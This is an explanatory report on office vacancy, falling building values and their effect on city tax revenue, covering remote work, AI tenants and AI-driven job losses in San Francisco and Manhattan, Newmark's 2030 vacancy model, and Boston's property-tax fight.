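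Manhattan's recovery makes the model's average forecast look too pessimistic for the borough, but the model allowed for a wide range of outcomes. In each simulated year there is a one-in-eight chance that the adjustment to remote work ends, after which tenants renew leases and rents grow as they did before 2020. Starting from 2023, the chance that the adjustment was over by 2025 is about 23 percent. Manhattan may be on one of these better paths. Even on those paths, office values in the model do not recover fully, because the stock of offices has shrunk by the time the adjustment ends.

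Estimates of the total value of New York's offices also differ widely. The Comptroller cites $472 billion for October 2025, while the valuation study's results imply only about $142 billion at the end of 2023. A two-year recovery could not explain such a gap, so the estimates must vary in what they count or how they value it. The percentage changes are probably more reliable than the dollar amounts.

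### Other cities

Manhattan accounted for 15.6 million of the 18.6 million square feet by which occupied office space grew nationally in 2025, according to figures in GlobeSt (2026), so it was not typical of the country. Dallas came second with 2.4 million.

Vacancy rates depend on which buildings a broker counts, so it is safest to compare figures from the same broker. For the third quarter of 2025, one article reported a national rate of 16.4 percent (GlobeSt, 2025), while another reported a rate of 22.5 percent from the broker JLL (GlobeSt, 2025). Both rates were falling, JLL's for the first time since 2019.

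By the second quarter of 2026 the recovery had spread. CBRE's *Top-Quality Space Leads Broadening Office Market Recovery* (2026) puts vacancy at 18.3 percent nationally, 12.3 percent in top-quality buildings and only 2.2 percent in top-quality buildings in Midtown Manhattan. Developers have 87 percent less space under construction than in 2020. Tenants who cannot find room in the best buildings may turn to older ones. In another analysis, CBRE finds that this starts when top-quality vacancy falls to about 10 to 12 percent.

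That has not yet rescued downtown Boston. The Downtown Boston Alliance (2026) reports vacancy of 25 to 26 percent in high-rise, mid-rise and low-rise buildings alike, even though leasing in Boston in the first half of 2026 was the highest since 2019. San Francisco had further to fall. In mid-2024, tenants leased only 65 percent of its office space, down from 95 percent at the end of 2019, and real rents on new leases were 35 percent lower by the end of 2023. AI companies have since taken a good deal of older space there. Nationally, new leasing in the second quarter of 2026 was still about 9 percent below its 2015–2019 average, according to Auchincloss (2026), in *What's Next for the U.S. Office Market?*

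### Losses that take years to appear

Loans delay losses much as leases do. An owner whose building has lost value can keep paying interest until the loan comes due, and the lender can extend it in the hope that prices recover. Nobody has to record a loss until the owner sells or defaults. In 2023, according to the Vital City essay, owners repaid about a third of the office loans that came due and defaulted on another third, while lenders extended or changed the rest. In the first quarter of 2024, owners defaulted on nearly 44 percent.

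By early 2026, lenders were becoming less willing to wait. The Real Deal (2026) reported that 12.34 percent of office loans in mortgage-backed securities (bundles of loans sold to investors) were delinquent in January, the highest share since records began in 2000. The rate was 12.33 percent in October, according to Multi-Housing News' *2026 CMBS Delinquency Rates* (2026). Distress among securitised loans has since shifted away from New York (Mulcahy, *CMBS Distress Shifts Away From New York*, 2026).

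Banks' commercial property loans look much healthier than securitised ones. *Commercial mortgage delinquencies rise, led by office-loan stress* (Once, 2026) gives a delinquency rate of 1.23 percent for bank loans in the third quarter of 2026, against 7.22 percent for securitised loans. Part of the difference is that banks count a loan as delinquent once it is 90 days overdue or they stop expecting full payment, while the securitised figure includes loans from 30 days overdue. Both figures cover shops, flats and hotels as well as offices.

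Sale prices measure losses more directly, but they reflect higher interest rates as well as remote work. The Vital City essay supports the researchers' forecast with an estimate by the research firm Green Street that American offices had lost 37 percent of their value since March 2022. But the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that same month, by 5.25 percentage points in all, and the researchers' model assumes that rates stay near their pre-2020 average. Some of the fall in prices would have happened even if everyone had returned to the office.

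Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who teaches at Columbia Business School and coined the phrase "urban doom loop", called the office market a "trainwreck in slow motion", according to Fortune (2023). In January 2024, he said New York had resisted the doom loop, partly because of tourism and people returning to the office. By 2026 he was more pessimistic again. In a Columbia Business School article, he says that office buildings are defaulting with "staggering losses" every day and that the country needs less office space than it used to. The school's *New York and Chicago Haven’t Escaped the Urban Doom Loop* (2026) reports that he still sees a risk to both cities.

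The evidence supports him better on loans than on leases. At the end of 2023, about two-thirds of New York's pre-pandemic leases had not yet come up for renewal, and the researchers expected vacancy to rise as they did. Many have since expired, yet the space available in Manhattan has fallen. The argument that the worst is still to come gets weaker there each year as fewer old leases remain. It is more convincing for older buildings whose loans are still coming due, and for cities such as Boston, where a quarter of downtown space is empty.

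### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like remote work, AI could let a firm do the same business with less space. Gupta and colleagues matched lease records with firms' attendance rules and found that firms that expected staff in the office four or five days a week leased 1 percent more space in 2023 than in 2019. Those that expected two or three days leased 9 percent less, and those that expected one day or none leased 41 percent less. A firm that replaced staff with AI would probably also wait for its lease to expire, then take a smaller space in a better building. Owners of older buildings would again lose the most, and building values would again fall further than rents because of fixed costs.

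AI could reduce demand for office space more per affected worker than remote work does. A firm that has half its staff work from home for half the week might keep most of its space, because it needs nearly as many desks as before if everyone comes in on the same day. A firm that replaced half its staff with AI could give up half its space.

The record since 2020 shows how a fall in demand affects office buildings, but it is a much poorer guide to what happens to a city's other taxes, because remote workers kept their pay. Suppose an analyst living in Queens earns $120,000 and uses 150 square feet of a Manhattan office. At an average rent of $78 per square foot, her employer pays about $11,700 a year for her space. If she starts working entirely from home and the firm gives up the space, the landlord loses that rent, but she still pays city income tax, shops in New York and lives in the same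 flat. If she moves to New Jersey, it collects her taxes instead of New York. If AI replaces her and she can't find similar work, the landlord loses the same rent and the tax on her salary disappears too. She may also have to move somewhere cheaper, which lowers demand for homes.

Remote work also arrived within weeks and then levelled off. AI is spreading from firm to firm, which may give owners more time to convert buildings into flats. But its effect on demand for offices may not level off. The valuation model assumes that firms eventually settle on how much space they need, after which the market behaves as it did before 2020. If AI keeps improving, a firm might need less space at each lease renewal than at the last.

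AI could also increase remote work. The Vital City essay warns that AI might make working from home easier and weaken hiring in professional services. Gupta and colleagues estimate that one more day a week at home would make the fall in New York office values by 2030 about 6 percent larger than in their main forecast, even if nobody lost a job.

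## AI and the demand for office space

Companies that build or sell AI are renting more office space, mostly in San Francisco, but AI may also reduce demand by letting other tenants manage with fewer staff. So far only the increase is easy to see in leasing records. *Stabilizing Footprints, Demand Shifts Drive U.S. Office Leasing in Q3* (Davis, 2026) reports that U.S. tenants leased 62 million square feet in the third quarter of 2026. BD+C's *Office demand is rebounding toward pre-pandemic peaks* (2026) reports that the property broker JLL finds demand close to its pre-pandemic peaks. AI could still be reducing other tenants' need for space, because existing leases would delay the effect on demand, as they did with remote work.

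### San Francisco's recovery

Anthropic's need for office space has grown quickly. In 2023 it had a team of 160 in a 17,000-square-foot building in San Francisco (Kaufman 2026, *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk*). It now has nearly 1 million square feet in the Financial District, including a building on a 13-year lease that it will fill in stages during 2027. Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026. That is about 190 square feet per employee, close to the national average for office workers, but some of its staff work in other cities, so the company has room to grow.

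The broker Cushman & Wakefield, which wrote the San Francisco chapter of PwC's *Markets to Watch*, puts the city's office vacancy rate at 29.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, down from a peak of 34.7 percent. It expects a rate of almost 25 percent once tenants move into space they have already leased. New leasing is on course to beat the 2014 record of 10.4 million square feet, and the average asking rent has reached $72.68 per square foot, the highest since 2023. Few forecasters expected this recovery, and in July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported a forecast that the city's rents would fall between 2025 and 2027.

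AI firms occupied about 10 percent of San Francisco's office space by August, according to CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco’s Office Market* (2026). They have accounted for 30 percent of the city's office leasing since 2023 and 29 percent of the space that tenants are now looking for, according to CBRE data in The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026). *AI and the Future of Office* (2026), by the broker Newmark, counts 4,500 AI startups that are headquartered in the city but work from apartments or shared offices, and many of these may later lease offices of their own.

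The boom is also spreading south from San Francisco. Neely (2026), in *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south*, reports that vacancy in Silicon Valley had fallen to 14.1 percent by the second quarter, helped by large leases from OpenAI and the data company Databricks. In earlier booms, companies such as Google and Apple started in the valley and later opened offices in San Francisco.

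Many of San Francisco's office buildings have gained little from the leasing. The best downtown towers are 13.4 percent vacant, and the worst are 35.2 percent vacant. The leasing also has not come with a general rise in technology jobs. By late 2025, national technology employment was 4.4 percent below its 2022 peak, and many of the areas with the most technology jobs had lost the most, according to PwC's *Property Type Outlook*.

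### Tenants that depend on investors

San Francisco companies raised about $281.5 billion of venture capital in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield. Nearly all of it went to AI, and 86 percent went to four companies. Newly funded companies can move quickly to lease offices. After raising $150 million, the marketing software company Hightouch toured about 20 Manhattan buildings and made an offer on 18,800 square feet less than 36 hours after its finance chief saw the space (Cryan and Neely, 2026, *New generation of AI tenants rewrites culture of office leasing*). Hightouch planned to double its staff of 400 within a year.

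Technology shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, after these startups had raised their money. The fall does not reduce the cash they hold, but it may make their next funding rounds smaller. Investors judge young companies partly by the share prices of similar listed ones, and when those prices fall, early backers find it harder to sell their stakes and invest in something new.

Rent is too small a cost to cause AI companies much trouble by itself. Newmark counted 7.5 million square feet occupied by AI firms in San Francisco in April 2026. At the city's average asking rent, that would cost about $545 million a year, while the companies outside the top four raised about $39 billion in nine months. A funding shortage would affect offices mainly by stopping companies from hiring. A startup that had leased a floor for 100 future employees would no longer need it and would probably offer it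 for sublease, competing with the city's landlords. Sublease space on offer in San Francisco has fallen 60 percent since its 2024 peak, but a funding shortage could quickly reverse that.

AI firms occupy 10 percent of the office market. If they gave back half of that space, vacancy would rise by 5 points to about 34 percent, nearly back to its peak. Long leases would slow the rise unless the firms failed. Kaufman warns that housing, workers and lenders are exposed to the same few companies. The median price of a single-family home in San Francisco rose 29 percent in a year.

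Manhattan depends much less on AI firms. According to Newmark, technology and media companies were looking for about 8.5 million square feet there in early 2026, and AI accounted for 10 to 11 percent of that, or about 0.9 million square feet. All tenants together leased 32.3 million square feet in 2025. Getlen (2026), in *How Bad Would an AI Bust Be for New York’s Office Market?*, suggests that AI's small share of demand could protect the borough in a bust. But the share is growing, and JLL's figures for June showed AI firms on course to lease more in Manhattan than they did in 2025, according to Schiavo (2026), in *Manhattan Subleasing Tightens as AI Firms Fuel Office Growth in Q2*.

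Cushman & Wakefield sees a 25 percent chance of an AI bust, in which firms adopt AI less than expected and office demand weakens and then recovers, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Cushman & Wakefield Study* (2026). It sees a 5 percent chance that AI replaces many workers and office demand stays weak for longer.

San Francisco could lose AI tenants while its other tenants cut staff. Competition might make AI so cheap that its makers earn less than investors hoped, and the low price would encourage banks and law firms to use more of it.

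### How Newmark forecasts vacancy in 2030

Newmark's April 2026 report is an unusually explicit attempt to measure the second effect. The model works in six steps.

1. Newmark starts from a forecast by Oxford Economics that American office-using employment will grow by 2.4 percent between 2025 and 2030 if AI has no particular effect.
2. It estimates what share of tasks firms could automate by 2030 in each of the three main office-using sectors, based on a World Economic Forum survey of over 1,000 employers.
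3. It converts automated tasks into lost jobs. If firms automate half of all tasks, they might cut half their jobs, or they might cut a quarter and give the remaining staff other work.
4. It adds the jobs that higher productivity would create, assuming that each 1 percent of extra output raises employment by 0.45 percent.
5. It runs the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, including how fast firms adopt AI and how much regulation slows them down.
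6. It multiplies the number of office workers by 192 square feet, the average space per worker in 2025, and compares the total with the office space it expects to exist in 2030.

In Newmark's base case, AI cancels nearly all the expected growth in office jobs. The table shows four of Newmark's five scenarios. The job growth in the moderate upside scenario and the vacancy without AI are inferred from Newmark's other figures.

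| Scenario | Change in office-using jobs by 2030 | Office vacancy in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | +2.4% | 19.8% |
| Moderate upside | about +2.8% | 19.5% |
| Base case | +0.3% | 21.5% |
| Severe downside | a fall of less than 2.5% | 23.5% |

The vacancy figures follow almost directly from the job figures. Tenants occupy a little under 80 percent of American office space, so a 1 percent drop in the number of workers raises vacancy by about 0.8 points if space per worker stays the same. In the base case, AI takes 2.1 points off job growth and adds about 1.7 points to vacancy.

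The number of jobs lost for each automated task therefore matters most, as Newmark acknowledges, and nobody can measure it in advance. Even its severe case assumes only a small loss of jobs. If AI removed 10 percent of office jobs by 2030, the same arithmetic would put national vacancy at about 30 percent, roughly San Francisco's current rate. Newmark would reply that its base case is already unusual, because office-using employment has not stagnated for five years without a recession since at least 1944.

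Some of the model's inputs are also becoming outdated. The employers' survey dates from 2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. Newmark cited a 6 percent fall in young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs up to September 2025, but the latest payroll records show a fall of about 11 percent.

The assumption of 192 square feet per worker could matter more than AI. Space per office worker fell by about 10 percent between early 2020 and 2025. Newmark treats the new level as settled, but it also reports that just under half of pre-pandemic leases have yet to expire and that tenants will keep adjusting. If space per worker fell by another 5 percent, vacancy would rise by about 4 points, more than twice the effect of AI in the base case. However, 70 percent of tenants now looking for space want to keep or expand their current space.

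Newmark's starting point is also uncertain. Its base case appears to leave vacancy almost unchanged, from 21.4 percent at the end of 2025 to 21.5 percent in 2030. But Newmark's *4Q25 U.S. Office Market Conditions & Trends* gives 20.4 percent for the end of 2025, and from that level vacancy would rise by about a point.

Owners could offset much of the rise in vacancy from AI by demolishing or converting old buildings. Developers have only 29 million square feet under construction, or 0.4 percent of existing space, according to CRE Daily's *AI Reshapes Office Demand as Miami Vacancy Tightens*. If owners took 2 percent of the country's office space off the market by 2030, vacancy would be about 1.6 percentage points lower, nearly enough to cancel the effect of AI in Newmark's base case.

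### Forecasters with something to sell

Newmark, JLL, CBRE and Cushman & Wakefield earn fees when tenants sign leases and investors buy buildings, so they have a reason to play down the risk to offices. Newmark predicts no broad recovery in its central forecast, which is not especially flattering to its own business. Its interests may have more influence on its advice to investors, which is to favour high-quality buildings in markets such as New York and Silicon Valley, where high rents bring brokers a larger commission on a lease of the same size.

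Evidence from central banks and academic economists, who are not in the business of leasing offices, so far fits a mild effect. In the Federal Reserve's January 2026 Beige Book, a collection of reports from business contacts, firms described small productivity gains and little change in staff numbers, according to Newmark. Some were not replacing people who left. Azar and his coauthors found lower pay but no detectable change in employment in office occupations exposed to AI, and lower pay alone does not reduce the number of desks a firm needs.

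This evidence covers only the first years of AI adoption, so it can't be used to predict how many office workers employers will need in 2030. In a Newmark survey, 80 percent of tenants could not say how AI would change their need for space over the next three years. Uncertain tenants may sign shorter leases for less space, which could lower building values before any jobs disappear.

### Which cities and buildings lose space

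Newmark has since extended its model to 50 metropolitan markets. In the base case, AI reduces office jobs in 39 markets, increases them in 7 and makes little difference in 4, according to *AI Will Not Empty Every Office. It Will Empty the Cheap Seats* (Kaufman, 2026). Kaufman also has an interest in the subject, as a developer who buys land and dated office parks.

| Metropolitan area | Effect of AI on office jobs by 2030 |
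|---|---|
| San Jose | +3.7% |
| San Francisco | +3.5% |
| Seattle | +2.5% |
| New York | +1.9% |
| San Antonio | −5.9% |
| Orlando | −5.9% |
| Memphis | −6.5% |
| Oklahoma City | −6.8% |
| Columbia, South Carolina | −7.0% |

Nationally, the model shows a net loss of about 608,000 office jobs and 136 million square feet of occupied space. These losses are probably relative to a future without AI, because the April base case still had slight job growth. The lost space is about 18 times what AI firms occupied in San Francisco in April. Houston and Dallas–Fort Worth together account for 26.5 million square feet of it, more than any other two markets.

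Newmark's choice of winners depends partly on how it treats wages. It takes high office wages in a city as a sign that skills are scarce there, and assumes that AI is more likely to help such workers than replace them. This assumption will tend to favour San Francisco and New York, whatever else is in the model. *Amid disruption, what can US office learn from retail?* (Oxford Economics, 2024) studied the same risk by county and came close to the opposite answer. It found that New York, San Francisco and Washington, along with Atlanta and Denver, were among the areas with the highest shares of workers displaced.

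The model also assumes that firms adopt only about a quarter of the automation available to them within five years. If they adopted it faster, the losses would be larger. Population growth could offset some of the losses in Houston and Dallas.

JLL expects AI to widen existing gaps between buildings, business functions and cities instead of reducing the need for space everywhere (Smithberg 2026, *AI Job Losses Won't Translate Directly Into Lower Office Demand*). The gap between buildings is already wide in Houston, where 4.4 percent of the space in the best downtown towers was vacant in early 2026, compared with 28.5 percent for downtown as a whole (CBRE 2026, *Houston Office Figures Q1*). A Houston bank that replaced its records clerks with AI might keep its floor in one of those towers and give up a back office in the suburbs.

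A moderate loss of tenants can leave an older Houston office building worth less than its land, because rents there are low and fixed running costs take a larger share of them. Newmark's *Office Buildings and Commercial Property Valuation Issues* (2025) puts average asking rents in October 2025 at $28.69 per square foot in Houston and $75.49 in Manhattan. Some Houston owners have already chosen demolition, but debts and reluctant lenders prevent others from doing the same, according to The Real Deal's *Houston’s office glut is fueling a demolition trend for mostly vacant properties* (2026).

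### Back offices first

Newmark's results suggest that AI will affect back offices in cheaper cities before the centres of expensive ones, and JLL's view is compatible with that. Newmark expects the largest gross losses in business operations, record-keeping, computer jobs, administrative support and finance. Companies spent years moving much of this work to cities like Dallas and San Antonio to save money.

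This is compatible with the finding by Eeckhout and his coauthors that earlier office automation went furthest in expensive cities. That automation left expensive cities with a smaller share of clerical jobs than cheap ones, so a new wave has proportionally fewer to remove there.

Suppose back-office staff hold 8 percent of office jobs in an expensive city and 14 percent in a cheap one. High wages might lead employers to cut 30 percent of those jobs in the expensive city and 25 percent in the cheap one. The expensive city would still lose a smaller share of its office jobs, 2.4 percent against 3.5 percent.

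The expensive city could lose the larger share of jobs once AI can do the work of analysts and junior lawyers. If these workers held 30 percent of office jobs in the expensive city and 15 percent in the cheap one, and employers cut a tenth of them in both, total losses would be 5.4 percent in the expensive city and 5 percent in the cheap one. Employers in the expensive city would also have a stronger reason to cut more of them, because their pay is high. Newmark's forecast of gains in New York and San Francisco depends on AI continuing to help these workers until 2030.

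## How falling office values reach city budgets

When a tenant gives up half its space, the landlord loses rent as soon as the lease ends, but the city may collect the same tax on the building for years afterwards. The assessor's estimate of the building's value, any appeal by the owner, the tax rate, and state limits on how much tax the city may raise can each delay the city's loss, reduce it, or shift it to other taxpayers, usually homeowners.

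### From an empty floor to lost revenue

Property assessments lag the market. Boston's tax bills for fiscal 2026, which ran from July 2025 to June 2026, used property values from 1 January 2025, and those reflected the market during 2024, according to the Boston Municipal Research Bureau's *New Growth Falls to Lowest Share in More Than a Decade* (2026). The city applies each year's new rates in the January bill. If a tenant left a Boston tower in February 2025, the first bill to reflect the loss would therefore arrive in January 2027. The delay can be longer in states that don't require annual reassessments.

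Assessors also tend to change values gradually. Boston Policy Institute's *The Fiscal Fallout of Boston's Empty Offices* (2024) points out that inflation accounts for part of the adjustment, because an unchanged assessment loses 2 to 3 percent of its real value each year.

Owners who think an assessment is too high can appeal to a state board. Their lenders have a reason to support them because a high tax bill makes a loan harder to repay. Boston office owners have filed a record number of appeals, according to CRE Daily's *Boston Offices See Record Tax Appeals Amid High Vacancies*. One landlord's assessments had dropped by 12 percent, but he thought the market value of his buildings had fallen far more.

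An appeal can also lead to a higher assessment. A legal foundation claims that Boston raised assessments on at least 150 commercial properties whose owners had appealed between 2023 and 2025 (Adams 2026, *Boston Increased Assessments on 150 Properties After Appeals*). The foundation is suing the city and calls the increases retaliation. The disputed tax is about $19 million, roughly half a percent of Boston's annual property tax revenue.

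Once assessments do fall, a short calculation gives the loss of revenue at an unchanged tax rate. Suppose a city draws 28 percent of its revenue from commercial property tax, offices pay 60 percent of that tax, and offices lose 40 percent of their value. The share of revenue lost is

0.28 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.067

or about 7 percent. A city that draws only 10 percent of its revenue from commercial property tax would lose 2.4 percent.

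The 60 percent is an assumption, but it fits Boston, where the Boston Policy Institute expected a 20 to 30 percent fall in office values to lower total commercial value by 12 to 18 percent. The 40 percent is close to the national loss that Gupta and colleagues estimated for 2019 to 2023. The table applies both figures to four cities, using the revenue shares that Goodman reports.

| City | Share of revenue from commercial property tax, fiscal 2024 | Revenue lost at an unchanged tax rate |
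|---|---|---|
| Boston | 28.3% | 6.8% |
| Dallas | 23.0% | 5.5% |
| Atlanta | 19.8% | 4.8% |
| Denver | 8.4% | 2.0% |

The table overstates the losses in Dallas or Atlanta if warehouses, shops and hotels make up more of the commercial property there than in Boston.

Few cities would leave their property tax rate unchanged as office values fall. Goodman notes that city councils adjust property tax rates more routinely than states adjust income or sales taxes. Falling office values therefore reduce city revenue mainly where a state cap or voters prevent a higher rate.

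### Studies of many cities

Researchers who have repeated this kind of calculation for dozens of cities mostly expect small losses. According to Goodman, the Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, looked at 47 cities in 2024 and found that commercial property tax supplied more than 20 percent of revenue in only five: Boston, Dallas, Knoxville, Madison, and Manchester, New Hampshire. The study measured how much cities depend on the tax, and the center still expected falling collections to cause budget problems for many local governments.

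In the same year, the credit rating agency Moody's directly estimated the losses from a sharp fall in commercial or office values. It found that most cities would lose less than 2 percent of their total revenue.

*The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Fiscal Health* (Chernick and Reschovsky, 2025) covers the most cities, at 135. It combines surveys of remote work with census data on jobs and wages by industry to estimate how much less commercial and industrial property each city would need. It also adds together the finances of all the governments that serve a city's residents, such as school districts and counties, because only some cities run their own schools. In the long run, it projects that the average city's property tax base will shrink by 8.4 percent but its capacity to raise revenue will fall by only 2.9 percent, since cities also have other taxes, fees and grants.

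Some cities are worse off than the average suggests. Chernick and Reschovsky found the largest falls in demand for commercial property in New York, Atlanta, San Francisco and Boston. The cities that remote work hurt most were generally in better financial health than others in 2021. But among the 15 with the largest losses of revenue capacity, Atlanta, Baton Rouge, Dallas, Mobile, and Columbus in Georgia were already fairly weak financially, and they would have trouble making up the loss without higher taxes, spending cuts or more state aid.

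Chapple, Forouhar and colleagues (2025) studied New York, San Francisco, Toronto and Vancouver in *Assessing the Doom Loop*. They related building occupancy, mobile phone activity and vacancy to one another, then predicted assessed values with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They ran five scenarios, from a recovery of office work to a further shift to remote work. Even in the worst scenario, the projected loss of downtown commercial property tax was minor for all four city budgets.

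A random forest cannot predict values outside the range of its training data. If assessors had not yet recorded the full fall in office values, the training data would contain few examples of it, and the model's worst case could be too mild. Chernick and Reschovsky avoid this weakness by starting from the demand for space instead of past assessments.

These studies are about remote work, and the small total losses they estimate assume that cities' other taxes hold up. That was reasonable when remote workers kept their pay, but AI could reduce wage and sales tax revenue in the same years that office values fall. Even with remote work, Quintanilla (2025) warns in *Fiscal Impacts of Work-from-Home on Commercial Property Values in the United States* that emptier offices also reduce revenue from sales tax, transit fares and service fees.

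### Boston's two tax rates

Boston relies on commercial property tax more than almost any other large American city, and state law lets its total property tax, or levy, keep growing while office values fall. Under Proposition 2½, which Massachusetts voters passed in 1980, a city may raise its levy limit each year by 2.5 percent, plus the tax on "new growth", meaning new buildings and other additions to its tax base. The levy also cannot exceed 2.5 percent of the total value of property in the city. City of Boston's *FY27 Property Taxes* puts the levy at only 1.5 percent of that value in fiscal 2026, so total values could fall by more than a third before the levy reached the ceiling.

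In fiscal 2026 the levy limit rose by $161.9 million, or 4.8 percent. Almost half of the increase came from new growth.

Boston taxes businesses at a higher rate than homes. State senator Will Brownsberger has set out the calculation step by step, and this is how it works with the figures for fiscal 2026.

1. The city divides the whole levy, about $3.52 billion, by the value of all taxable property, $228.6 billion. The result is an overall rate of 1.54 percent.
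2. It multiplies this by 1.75, the most that state law allows, to get a business rate of 2.696 percent.
3. It applies the business rate to $70.4 billion of business property, which raises $1.90 billion.
4. Owners of residential property owe the remaining $1.62 billion.
5. The city exempts up to $351,108 of the value of each owner-occupied home. That leaves $130.9 billion of residential value to tax, so the residential rate is 1.24 percent.

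Businesses' share of the levy is therefore always 1.75 times their share of property value. When their share of value fell from 32.0 percent in fiscal 2025 to 30.8 percent in fiscal 2026, their share of the levy fell from 55.9 to 53.9 percent. Residential owners now pay their largest share of the levy in at least four decades.

The Boston Municipal Research Bureau's *Unpacking Boston's Residential Property Tax Exemption* (2026) shows how this has affected residential owners.

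| Fiscal year | Residential assessed value | Residential levy | Residential tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $127.1 billion | $1.12 billion | 1.067% |
| 2022 | $131.9 billion | $1.18 billion | 1.088% |
| 2023 | $141.5 billion | $1.25 billion | 1.074% |
| 2024 | $147.2 billion | $1.33 billion | 1.090% |
| 2025 | $154.0 billion | $1.48 billion | 1.158% |
| 2026 | $158.2 billion | $1.62 billion | 1.240% |

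The rate barely moved until fiscal 2025, when business property values fell for the first time in over a decade, almost five years after tenants began working from home.

Residential owners paid about $140 million more in fiscal 2026 than the year before, and falling business values caused about $35 million of that, a quarter of the increase. About half of the increase would have happened even if the residential share of the levy had stayed the same, because the whole levy grew by 4.8 percent. The other half came from the rise in that share, and rising home values contributed as much to it as falling business values did.

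### Two forecasts for Boston

The Boston Policy Institute published its forecast in February 2024, using work by the Center for State Policy Analysis at Tufts University. The institute expected office values to fall 20 to 30 percent by 2029, leaving Boston $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion short over five years. Making up the loss from homeowners alone would take a residential tax increase of 25 to 30 percent.

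In June 2025 the same groups called that forecast too optimistic. They predicted that office values would fall 35 to 45 percent and leave the city $1.7 billion short over five years, according to GlobeSt. Axios' *Boston's commercial property poised to lose more value, and more city revenue* (2025) gives a range of $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion for the shortfall across three scenarios. Mayor Michelle Wu disputed the forecast, saying the city's final valuations for 2024 showed no change on that scale (WBUR, 2025). The assessed value of Boston's offices had still fallen 9 percent in fiscal 2025.

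Assessments since then look closer to the forecast than to the mayor's view. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *FY2026 Tax Levies, Assessed Values and Tax Rates* shows that Boston's commercial property lost $1.8 billion of assessed value in fiscal 2025 and another $2.4 billion in fiscal 2026. That is a drop of almost 7 percent in two years, or about 11 percent after adjusting for inflation of 2.5 percent a year. If offices are 60 percent of commercial property, the June forecast implies a real fall in commercial values of 21 to 27 percent over five years, so the city is roughly on that path. Existing buildings lost more than these totals show, because the totals include new construction.

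The forecast shortfall has not appeared because Boston raised its tax rates, while the forecast assumed they would stay the same. The forecasters estimated that filling the five-year gap would take a residential rate of between 1.27 and 1.38 percent. The rate was already 1.24 percent in fiscal 2026.

### The argument over who should pay

Wu wanted businesses to bear more of the change. To go above the 1.75 multiplier, Boston needs a special state law, which it must request through a home rule petition. The city council, both chambers of the legislature and the governor must all approve it. Wu first made the request in 2024, and the state House of Representatives supported it, but it stalled in the Senate. By that autumn the mayor's office was warning of a 28 percent jump in residents' quarterly bills, according to WBUR's *Mayor Wu says Boston residents will face $500 tax bill jump* (2024).

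Wu tried again in 2025, and in January 2026 senators rejected a version of her plan by 33 votes to 5, Banker & Tradesman reported. The plan would have allowed a multiplier of up to 1.815 in fiscal 2027, falling to 1.78 by fiscal 2029. Senator Michael Rush, who proposed it on her behalf, said recent tax increases had fallen hardest on older people on fixed incomes. Brownsberger replied that the plan would cut taxes for the owner of a mansion and raise them for the owner of a small garage.

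The two sides were arguing over a fairly small sum. With fiscal 2026 values, a multiplier of 1.815 would have moved about $70 million in taxes from residential owners to businesses, lowering the residential levy by about 4 percent. The change in shares added roughly that much to residential bills in that year alone, so another year like it would have canceled the relief.

Senators voted 37 to 1 for a different bill, which would let cities offer rebates and credits to some taxpayers when the residential levy rises by more than 10 percent in a year. Boston's residential levy rose by about 11 percent in fiscal 2025 but by slightly less than 10 percent in fiscal 2026, so the bill would not have allowed relief in 2026, when homeowners faced the larger dollar increase.

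Wu then backed challengers to Brownsberger and Nick Collins, the two senators who had led the opposition. Collins won his September primary with about 54 percent of the vote. Brownsberger was ahead by 61 votes in unofficial results the next day (Smith 2026, *Collins survives Wu-backed primary challenge, Brownsberger-Lander race too close to call*).

### The latest bills

The average property tax bill on a Boston single-family home rose 13 percent, or $780, in fiscal 2026. The Dorchester Reporter's *Wu renews call for Legislature to act on city tax measure* puts the increase since fiscal 2023 at 34 percent. Because the city collected the whole year's increase in the last two of four quarterly bills, the January 2026 bill was about 26 percent higher than the one before.

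The 13 percent increase is larger than the rise in the residential levy partly because of the exemption for owner-occupied homes. The figures imply that the average single-family home was worth about $900,000, roughly 4 percent more than a year earlier. The exemption grew by only 2 percent, so the home's taxable value rose by 5.5 percent, and the city also raised the tax rate by 7.1 percent. Landlords and other owners who live elsewhere get no exemption. The Research Bureau calculates that the exemption shifted $280 million of tax onto the remaining residential value.

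Office values also affect Boston's budget through new growth, which depends on developers putting up new buildings. New growth from commercial property fell to $30.9 million in fiscal 2026, less than half its level two years earlier. The city expects only $40 million of new growth of all kinds in fiscal 2027, compared with $78.1 million the year before. Property tax revenue rises by 3.6 percent in the fiscal 2027 budget, the slowest rate in nearly thirty years, according to the Boston Municipal Research Bureau (2026). The city also expects sharp falls in building permit fees and interest on investments. It had already cut 500 positions in its fiscal 2026 budget, and Wu asked departments to plan for 2 percent less in fiscal 2027. The council sets tax rates each December, so homeowners will see the new rates in their January 2027 bills.

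Cambridge had more room than Boston to raise its business tax rate. Its commercial property lost $1.2 billion of assessed value in fiscal 2025, but the city had kept the rate below the state maximum, which Boston has used in both recent years. In September 2026 the Cambridge council moved to the maximum, raising the commercial rate by 21 percent and the residential rate by only 4 percent (Fu 2026, *Cambridge Increases Property Taxes for Second Consecutive Year*).

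### Atlanta, Dallas, Denver and Philadelphia

Atlanta's budget is in better shape than its downtown office market. More than 30 percent of downtown office space was vacant in mid-2025, and developers have built no new offices there in 20 years. Even so, the city expected $389 million of property tax in fiscal 2026, up from $281 million three years earlier, because home values were high and developers were building elsewhere in the city. Goodman reports that the city's fiscal 2025 deficit came mostly from police overtime. But more office owners are now appealing their assessments.

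Dallas has had too much office space since oil prices crashed in 1986, so part of its 21.5 percent office vacancy rate long predates remote work. Texas bars the city from raising its property tax levy by more than 3.5 percent a year without a vote, so a boom in house prices cannot fully make up for falling office values. Dallas closed a library and three community pools in its fiscal 2026 budget. Goodman attributes the budget strain to state limits and rising costs, including the cost of a local ballot measure that requires the city to hire about 900 police officers.

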